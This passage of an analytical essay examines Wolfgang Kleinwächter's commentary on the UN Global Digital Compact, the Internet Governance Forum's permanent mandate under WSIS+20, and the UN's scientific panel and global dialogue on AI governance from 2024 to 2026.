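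The best argument for Kleinwächter's position is that a second annual forum would have made it even harder for small civil society groups to keep up. Komaitis pointed out that they already struggled with the number of processes. Guterres's best argument is that the Compact also covers the digital economy, data and AI. Kleinwächter could answer that the broad definition of Internet governance includes most of this, but a broad mandate does not by itself give the IGF the expertise or staff to follow it all.

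### Waiting for WSIS+20

In July 2024, after states had broken the silence procedure on Revision 3, the DENIC report on April to July made the case for leaving the disputed parts to WSIS+20. Whose case this was is not entirely clear. The report names Komaitis and Fiona Alexander, who had spent more than 20 years negotiating digital policy for the US Department of Commerce, only in its sentence on the harm a bad compact could do. That sentence can mean either that they held this view or that they had noticed it gaining support.

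Kleinwächter does not attribute the argument for waiting for WSIS+20 to anyone, and it is probably his own. In April, Komaitis called the zero draft "a serious proposal", saw no need to panic and did not argue for a delay. He wanted negotiators to move more of the discussion to Geneva, where the specialised agencies are, and to keep UN reform separate from Internet governance.

Delay had some advantages, because WSIS+20 had to decide on the IGF's future anyway and the CSTD had recommended an open process in Geneva with stakeholder consultations. But in July nobody knew whether the review would follow that model or take place mainly among governments in New York, as the Compact negotiations had. If it moved to New York, states could have repeated the same dispute there a year later.

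The Compact also helped the IGF. At the Riyadh meeting in December 2024, many participants argued that renewing the forum's mandate was now a technical matter, because heads of state had just recognised it as the primary platform for discussing Internet governance. Kleinwächter took up this argument too. According to the July report, a last-minute compromise would be valuable mainly as a "positive political signal", and that signal was useful to the IGF before its mandate ran out.

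### The IGF in the adopted text

In the DENIC report on the third quarter of 2024, Kleinwächter concluded that the Compact praised the IGF but did not strengthen it. He cited paragraph 28, which calls the IGF the "primary multi-stakeholder platform", and paragraph 29(b), under which it still depends on voluntary funding. The Compact's text supports both points. The final funding clause is weaker than the one in Revision 2 and ties the money partly to participation from developing countries.

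Paragraph 27 of the Compact improved late in the negotiations. Revision 3 called for Internet governance to remain "global in nature", with all groups involved. The adopted text says "global and multi-stakeholder in nature". Kleinwächter quotes the new wording without mentioning the change. He pays more attention to the reference to "enhanced cooperation" that governments added alongside it.

Kleinwächter is less reliable on the follow-up. He wrote that governments had agreed "only" on a review conference in 2027, but they also promised to implement the Compact by building on the WSIS forums, "in particular" the IGF and its national and regional initiatives. They left the question of how to WSIS+20. He also thought it unclear whether non-state actors would take part in the 2027 review. The Compact provides for "meaningful participation of all stakeholders", including the IGF, so only the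 form of their participation was undecided.

Kleinwächter wrote that the UN would set up a new office in New York to support the Compact and the UN's work on AI, and that this could shift the balance away from Geneva. The Compact only requests a proposal for an office and does not specify a location, but he was right about the location. In CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2026*, he lists the UN's digital office, ODET, among the secretariats in New York. It is harder to say whether ODET has taken influence from Geneva. The final WSIS+20 negotiations took place in New York although the CSTD had wanted Geneva, but this does not show that the office was responsible. Kleinwächter wrote after Riyadh that ODET's predecessor, the Tech Envoy's office, had created new opportunities to strengthen the IGF.

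ICANN was happier with the text. In *Key Takeaways from the U.N. Global Digital Compact Process* (2024), Veni Markovski, its vice-president for UN engagement, called the Internet governance passages a "positive development". He counted support for the IGF among the gains but did not mention its funding or the new office. The Compact also lists the technical community separately, a success for ICANN, which had objected in 2023 when Guterres and his envoy treated that community as part of civil society.

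The two assessments mostly differ in what they cover. Both men welcomed the principles and the recognition of the technical community, and both were equally critical of the process, which Markovski did not want governments to repeat at WSIS+20. But Kleinwächter also asked what the IGF would be able to do after the summit, and the lack of money matters more to that question than the praise does.

### A permanent forum

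On 17 December 2025 the UN General Assembly concluded the WSIS+20 review and made the IGF a permanent institution. Ermert's *Internet Governance*, a report for the German technology site heise, described the session as remarkably short. Technical operators welcomed the permanent mandate the next day, according to CADE's *Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism welcomes WSIS+20 outcome on internet governance*. In his 2026 outlook, Kleinwächter called the outcome "successful" and wrote that it had "lit some candles of hope". He had worried that governments would use the forum's renewal as a bargaining chip, which the permanent mandate prevents.

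Governments argued about a separate track for themselves at the IGF. Kleinwächter saw the proposal as another attempt to bring domain names and addresses under government control, and reported that it had failed. But it did not fail entirely. CADE reports that the final text calls on the forum to facilitate "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders", so governments got their dialogue, but not one that excludes everyone else. The dispute also suggests that the founders' fear of a battlefield was reasonable, since governments were competing over a forum that still takes no decisions.

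The review did not settle how to fund the IGF or the wider WSIS goals. Kleinwächter wrote that the Secretary-General would have to propose sustainable funding for the IGF by August 2026. Global Partners Digital (2025) noted that governments had left the financing of the WSIS goals to an internal task force that would review existing capacities. The IGF also needed new members for its leading bodies and, in Kleinwächter's view, a strategy for the next ten years.

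The IGF did not become the venue for the Compact's follow-up either. The task of linking WSIS to the Compact went largely to the UN bodies responsible for the action lines. The review also mandated the UN's inter-agency group on the information society to bring stakeholders together, though the group's own members are intergovernmental organisations. Kleinwächter saw this as a chance for the secretariats in New York and Geneva to show that they could cooperate, and wrote that it remained to be seen how they would organise it.

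## Whether AI needs its own form of governance

In his CircleID outlook of January 2024, Kleinwächter argued that AI does not need its own form of governance, because the Tunis Agenda's broad definition of Internet governance, which includes public policy as well as technical resources, already addresses all the governance problems of AI. He thought newer terms such as "AI governance", "data governance" and "cyber governance" had created more confusion than clarity. He expected "definition wars" and a more fragmented Internet if diplomats kept "Internet governance" for technical matters and used new terms for political ones.

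In his UN statement of 13 February, also published on CircleID, Kleinwächter said that AI policy should be open, transparent, inclusive and bottom-up, like Internet policy, and that governments would fail if they made it behind closed doors. He conceded that there are "specifics" and that the approach needs "fine-tuning", but he did not explain what would have to change for AI.

### How far the definition reaches

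His complaint about terminology is the weakest part of the argument. In the post that contains the UN statement, he announced the Digital Governance Discussion Group, whose name includes one of the terms he objected to. People can talk about "AI governance" without wanting a different way of making rules. The complaint makes more sense as a point about negotiations. A single definition makes it harder for a government that dislikes the multistakeholder approach to accept that approach for domain names and then insist that AI is a new subject, on which it has never agreed to anything.

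But the definition fits AI only in part, because it is about rules that shape the evolution and use of the Internet. It clearly covers a chatbot on a website, but probably not software that reads X-rays on a hospital's own computers. In February Kleinwächter listed AI among "Internet-related issues", which is narrower than his claim in January. The general idea that governments, companies and civil society should make rules together applies to AI, but it would apply equally to medicines or air travel, and it doesn't settle how much say each group should have. Kleinwächter added to the definition the stronger requirement that the process be bottom-up.

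By the end of 2024 he was more careful. In DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment October to December 2024*, he reported a dispute at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in Riyadh about how AI governance differs from Internet, data and cyber governance. One suggestion was to speak of "governance in the digital age" and then name the specifics of each field. He concluded that a "specific definition of AI governance" could sensibly start from the Tunis definition. That is easier to defend than his original position, but it means accepting that AI needs its own definition. He also wrote that AI was increasingly becoming a topic in its own right.

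### Differences between AI and the Internet

Internet governance grew out of the need to coordinate shared technical resources. A domain name has to lead to the same place everywhere, so network operators had reason to cooperate even where no law required it. In his 2024 outlook, Kleinwächter calls this a philosophy of sharing, in which whatever works for my neighbour also works for me. AI developers depend on each other much less. A company can train and sell a model without agreeing on anything with its rivals, and the model may harm people who are not the company's customers. Governments usually deal with such risks through product safety law, with duties, inspections and penalties that a voluntary community would find hard to impose.

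Kleinwächter recalled that in the 1990s there was broad support for leaving the Internet alone because it wasn't broken. By 2024, he wrote, most governments and stakeholders agreed that AI needed some kind of regulation, but nobody knew how to do it. Some wanted detailed duties and outright bans, and others wanted general principles first and details once the effects were clearer. He placed the EU closer to the first group and the United States closer to the second.

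The EU's AI Act shows how much governing AI differs from coordinating domain names. It sorts AI applications into four risk categories, and national market surveillance authorities supervise them. This puts public authorities in charge, which the Tunis Agenda allows because it leaves public policy to states. Business, science and civil society were still to help develop codes of conduct under the Act. This is a more modest kind of shared policymaking than Kleinwächter asks for, but it may be more realistic for product safety.

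He has less to say about corporate control. In his DENIC report on the third quarter of 2024, he passed on a UN expert group's warning that a few actors could monopolise AI. His previous DENIC report mentioned complaints from civil society that the group was too friendly to industry. He does not ask what this means for his own argument. If a few companies control the most capable models, giving "the private sector" a larger share in decisions partly means giving it to the companies that the rules are supposed to restrain.

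He takes military use of AI more seriously. His 2024 outlook describes AI in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and he noted that both the AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention leave out military uses. He also reported, without objecting, that former US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger wanted Washington and Beijing to negotiate on AI on the model of the Cold War's SALT talks on nuclear weapons, although secret talks between two governments would hardly be open or bottom-up.

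Two years later Kleinwächter had found some support for the multistakeholder approach even on military AI. According to his CircleID outlook for 2026, a global commission on military AI recommended the approach in July 2025, and a UN resolution then planned three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in summer 2026, open to all stakeholders. The resolution received 167 votes in favor and five against, including those of the United States, Israel, Russia and North Korea. Kleinwächter wondered whether the meeting was a reason for hope. It was a modest one, since the participants were to exchange views rather than negotiate, and several important military powers had opposed the resolution.

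### ICANN, the IAEA and the IPCC as models

Kleinwächter wrote in January 2024 that the institutions of the early Internet were non-governmental, while politicians now wanted intergovernmental ones for AI. As examples, he noted that Guterres had referred in the Security Council to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had proposed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model at a G20 summit. The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities to check that states do not divert material to weapons. The IPCC assesses published research for governments but cannot inspect anyone or set rules. The UN's expert group had examined more than twenty models, most of them intergovernmental, but had not yet chosen one.

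Kleinwächter asked, "Would something like an ICANN make sense for AI?" He presented the multistakeholder management of the Internet as the kind of "innovation in policy making" that Kofi Annan had called for two decades earlier, and hoped AI would prompt the next one. He didn't say what such a body would do.

That is a serious gap, because ICANN's influence comes from coordinating the directory of top-level domains. Anyone who wants to run a domain such as .de needs an entry in that directory, and ICANN can attach conditions to new entries. AI developers need no such entry, so an ICANN for AI could bring the right people together but would need some other source of authority, perhaps a law or a condition for selling to governments. The IAEA model has a similar difficulty, since inspectors need something they can find and measure, and software, unlike uranium, is easy to copy.

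The IPCC model requires the least authority, because scientists can assess research without controlling any company or state. The UN largely followed this model.

### The AI chapter in the drafts

Every draft of the Compact provided for a scientific panel, an international exchange on AI policy and help for developing countries to build their own AI capacity. The planned participants in the exchange changed several times across the United Nations zero draft, Revisions 1, 2 and 3, and the adopted text.

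| Version (2024) | Participants in the AI dialogue | Money for AI capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, April | Experts from civil society, academia, business, the technical community and government AI offices | Fund, $100 million at launch |
| Revision 1, May | Government experts, in a "contact group" | Fund, $100 million at launch |
| Revision 2, June | Member states, informed by stakeholders' input | Fund, no amount |
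| Revision 3, July | Governments and all relevant stakeholders | Request for financing options |
| Adopted text, September | Governments and all relevant stakeholders | Request for voluntary financing options |

By Kleinwächter's standard, Revisions 1 and 2 were therefore worse on AI than the zero draft. Yet he praised Revision 2 for strengthening the multistakeholder approach. In his July report, he noted that the AI chapter was still under criticism but did not mention that the AI dialogue had become a meeting of governments. He was paying more attention to the passages on Internet governance, which Revision 2 improved. If AI belongs under the same definition, the change in the AI dialogue should have worried him at least as much.

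Negotiators also reduced the UN's own role in AI governance, which was "central" in the zero draft, "vital" in Revision 1, "critical" in Revision 2 and "important" in Revision 3. After the zero draft, they dropped the panel's task of giving early warnings. Revision 1 extended the panel's work to other emerging technologies, and Revision 2 limited it to AI again.

Capacity building survived better than the fund. Revision 3 still encouraged partnerships to give developing countries access to open models, training data and computing power, and encouraged those countries to cooperate on data sets suited to local languages and needs. But it relied on existing UN programmes and on investment, "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy", so the countries that most needed help had no guarantee of getting it.

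### Duplication and the UN advisory body

In his July report, Kleinwächter objected that the new bodies could duplicate existing ones such as the IGF. This objection is more convincing for the AI dialogue than for the panel. The IGF discusses AI every year, in more than 30 sessions at Riyadh alone, and the ITU has held its AI for Good summit since 2017. The closest equivalent to the panel was outside the UN. A scientific report on the safety of advanced AI by independent experts, discussed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, already did some of what the panel was supposed to do.

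The UN's advisory body on AI argued for new institutions in *Governing AI for Humanity*. A 20-page version leaked on 2 July 2024, and the body presented its final report on 20 September, two days before the summit adopted the Compact. The final report's seven recommendations were a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange on standards, a network for capacity development, a global fund, a data framework and an AI office in the UN Secretariat.

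The best evidence from the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI was that most countries were absent from existing initiatives. It looked at seven international AI initiatives, including those of the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe, and found that only seven countries took part in all of them and 118 took part in none. These figures, which Kleinwächter reported, weaken the objection about duplication, because a forum may repeat what others are doing and still be the first to admit most of the world's countries. The IGF was already open to those countries, but it did not offer them a scientific assessment or a meeting at which governments were expected to discuss AI policy.

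Having too many forums can also be an argument for a UN dialogue. In his report on Riyadh, Kleinwächter wrote that many developing countries lacked the capacity to follow all the AI meetings, and that AI therefore had to be discussed and regulated centrally at the UN. It isn't clear whether this was his own view or the participants'.

In July Kleinwächter called the advisory body's recommendations "very similar" to the Compact's AI chapter, and in September he wrote that the Compact had "already implemented" three of them: the panel, the dialogue and the office. The September claim was premature, because governments had promised to set up the panel and the dialogue but had only asked for a proposal on the office.

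"Implemented" is also misleading because the zero draft proposed all three bodies on 1 April, three months before the leak. By Kleinwächter's account, the advisory body's interim report of December 2023 had not yet proposed an institution. The UN Tech Envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, was a member of the advisory body, and if Kleinwächter is right that Gill's office wrote the Compact's drafts, the two sets of proposals probably developed together.

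### The link to WSIS

In his September report, Kleinwächter called the AI recommendations "a new element" of the Compact. But he wrote that the Compact also linked AI closely to Internet and data governance, and referred generally to WSIS "and thus also to the Tunis Agenda's definition". He expected this to influence later arguments about what to call governance in the digital age.

The Compact refers to the Tunis Agenda but does not place AI under the Agenda's definition of Internet governance, although the negotiators could have done so in a single sentence. Governments commit themselves to the WSIS outcomes, including the Tunis Agenda, in the opening part of the Compact and return to them in the passage on Internet governance under the third objective. AI is covered separately under the fifth objective, which relies on international law and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and does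 not mention WSIS.

The AI chapter supports a weaker version of his point. It calls for an "agile", multidisciplinary and adaptable multistakeholder approach, so governments accepted for AI a principle familiar from WSIS, though without adopting the old definition.

In two places in his September report, Kleinwächter wrongly wrote that the Compact's AI dialogue would take place twice a year. The zero draft and Revision 2 called for an annual dialogue, and the adopted text sets no frequency, requiring only that the dialogue be held alongside existing UN meetings. He probably took the idea from the advisory body's leaked text, which he had reported in July as recommending a "bi-annual" dialogue.

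### The panel and the dialogue since 2024

Governments worked out the details in 2025. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) compiled points from consultations with states on 17 January and 19 February. The negotiators also consulted stakeholders on 18 February, but the paper attributes its main elements only to the consultations with states. As in the Compact negotiations, stakeholders could not see what their input had changed.

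States adopted the resulting resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August. The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI, so they cannot address the arms race that worried Kleinwächter. It is weakly linked to WSIS because it recalls earlier UN resolutions, including the one of December 2024 that prepared the WSIS+20 review.

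The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. They must disclose conflicts of interest, no more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Each year they produce one summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. By contrast, the IPCC's members are governments, which approve the summaries of its reports line by line. The AI panel has more freedom over its text, though governments still appoint its members.

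The dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its plenary is open to all stakeholders but includes a high-level segment for governments. Neither body has a secure budget, because the resolution asks the UN to support them from existing resources and invites voluntary contributions. A similar arrangement has kept the IGF short of money.

States launched the dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*. In his CircleID outlook for 2025, Kleinwächter had called AI the top issue of the year but simply listed the two AI bodies among the coming events. He also wrote there that WSIS+20 needed no new institutions, but he did not repeat his warning about duplication for the AI bodies.

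In January 2026 Kleinwächter was mainly concerned with politics. He wrote that most UN members, especially in the Global South, welcomed the panel and the dialogue, and that China and the EU supported them but the United States did not. Michael Kratsios, an adviser to President Trump, had told the Security Council that his government totally rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Microsoft, Google and Meta were nevertheless interested in both initiatives. China was also promoting a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai, and Kleinwächter could not tell whether it would be an international organisation or an NGO controlled by the Chinese party leadership.

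Kleinwächter does not return to his earlier question about ICANN in that outlook. He had asked which kind of institution would suit AI, but by 2026 the more pressing problem was whether the leading AI powers would cooperate with any institution. The panel's appointment was also late. Applications had closed on 31 October 2025, but Guterres had not yet nominated the members when Kleinwächter wrote.

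The panel's report was on the programme for the dialogue's first meeting, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to Digital Watch's *United Nations to hold first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva*. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with business and civil society. All 193 were entitled to attend, but the reported attendance was lower. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives 163 country delegations, more than 3,000 participants and over 1,000 stakeholder organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

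Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reports that the co-chairs invited non-state actors, as well as governments, to apply to co-chair the thematic discussions. This offered them a larger role than the two-minute statements that Kleinwächter criticised in 2024. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* praised the co-chairs for bringing in diverse groups and called the dialogue a "welcome beginning", but also recommended ways to make the second meeting more inclusive. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, saw the meeting as a rare opportunity at a time when other ways of cooperating were disappearing.

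The worry about duplication was partly justified. The UN system held the dialogue, AI for Good and the WSIS Forum, all large digital meetings, in Geneva within six days. This saved small delegations some travel, but Kleinwächter could fairly ask why AI and the information society still needed separate events.

Participation faces a harder test in 2027, when the dialogue moves to New York. Its co-chairs must then hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Compact. The co-chairs must take stakeholders' contributions into account, but only governments will decide what is agreed. The review may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue. In January 2026, Kleinwächter suggested that the UN could prepare the review with another Informal Multistakeholder Sounding Board, like the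 one that relayed messages between governments and other stakeholders during WSIS+20.
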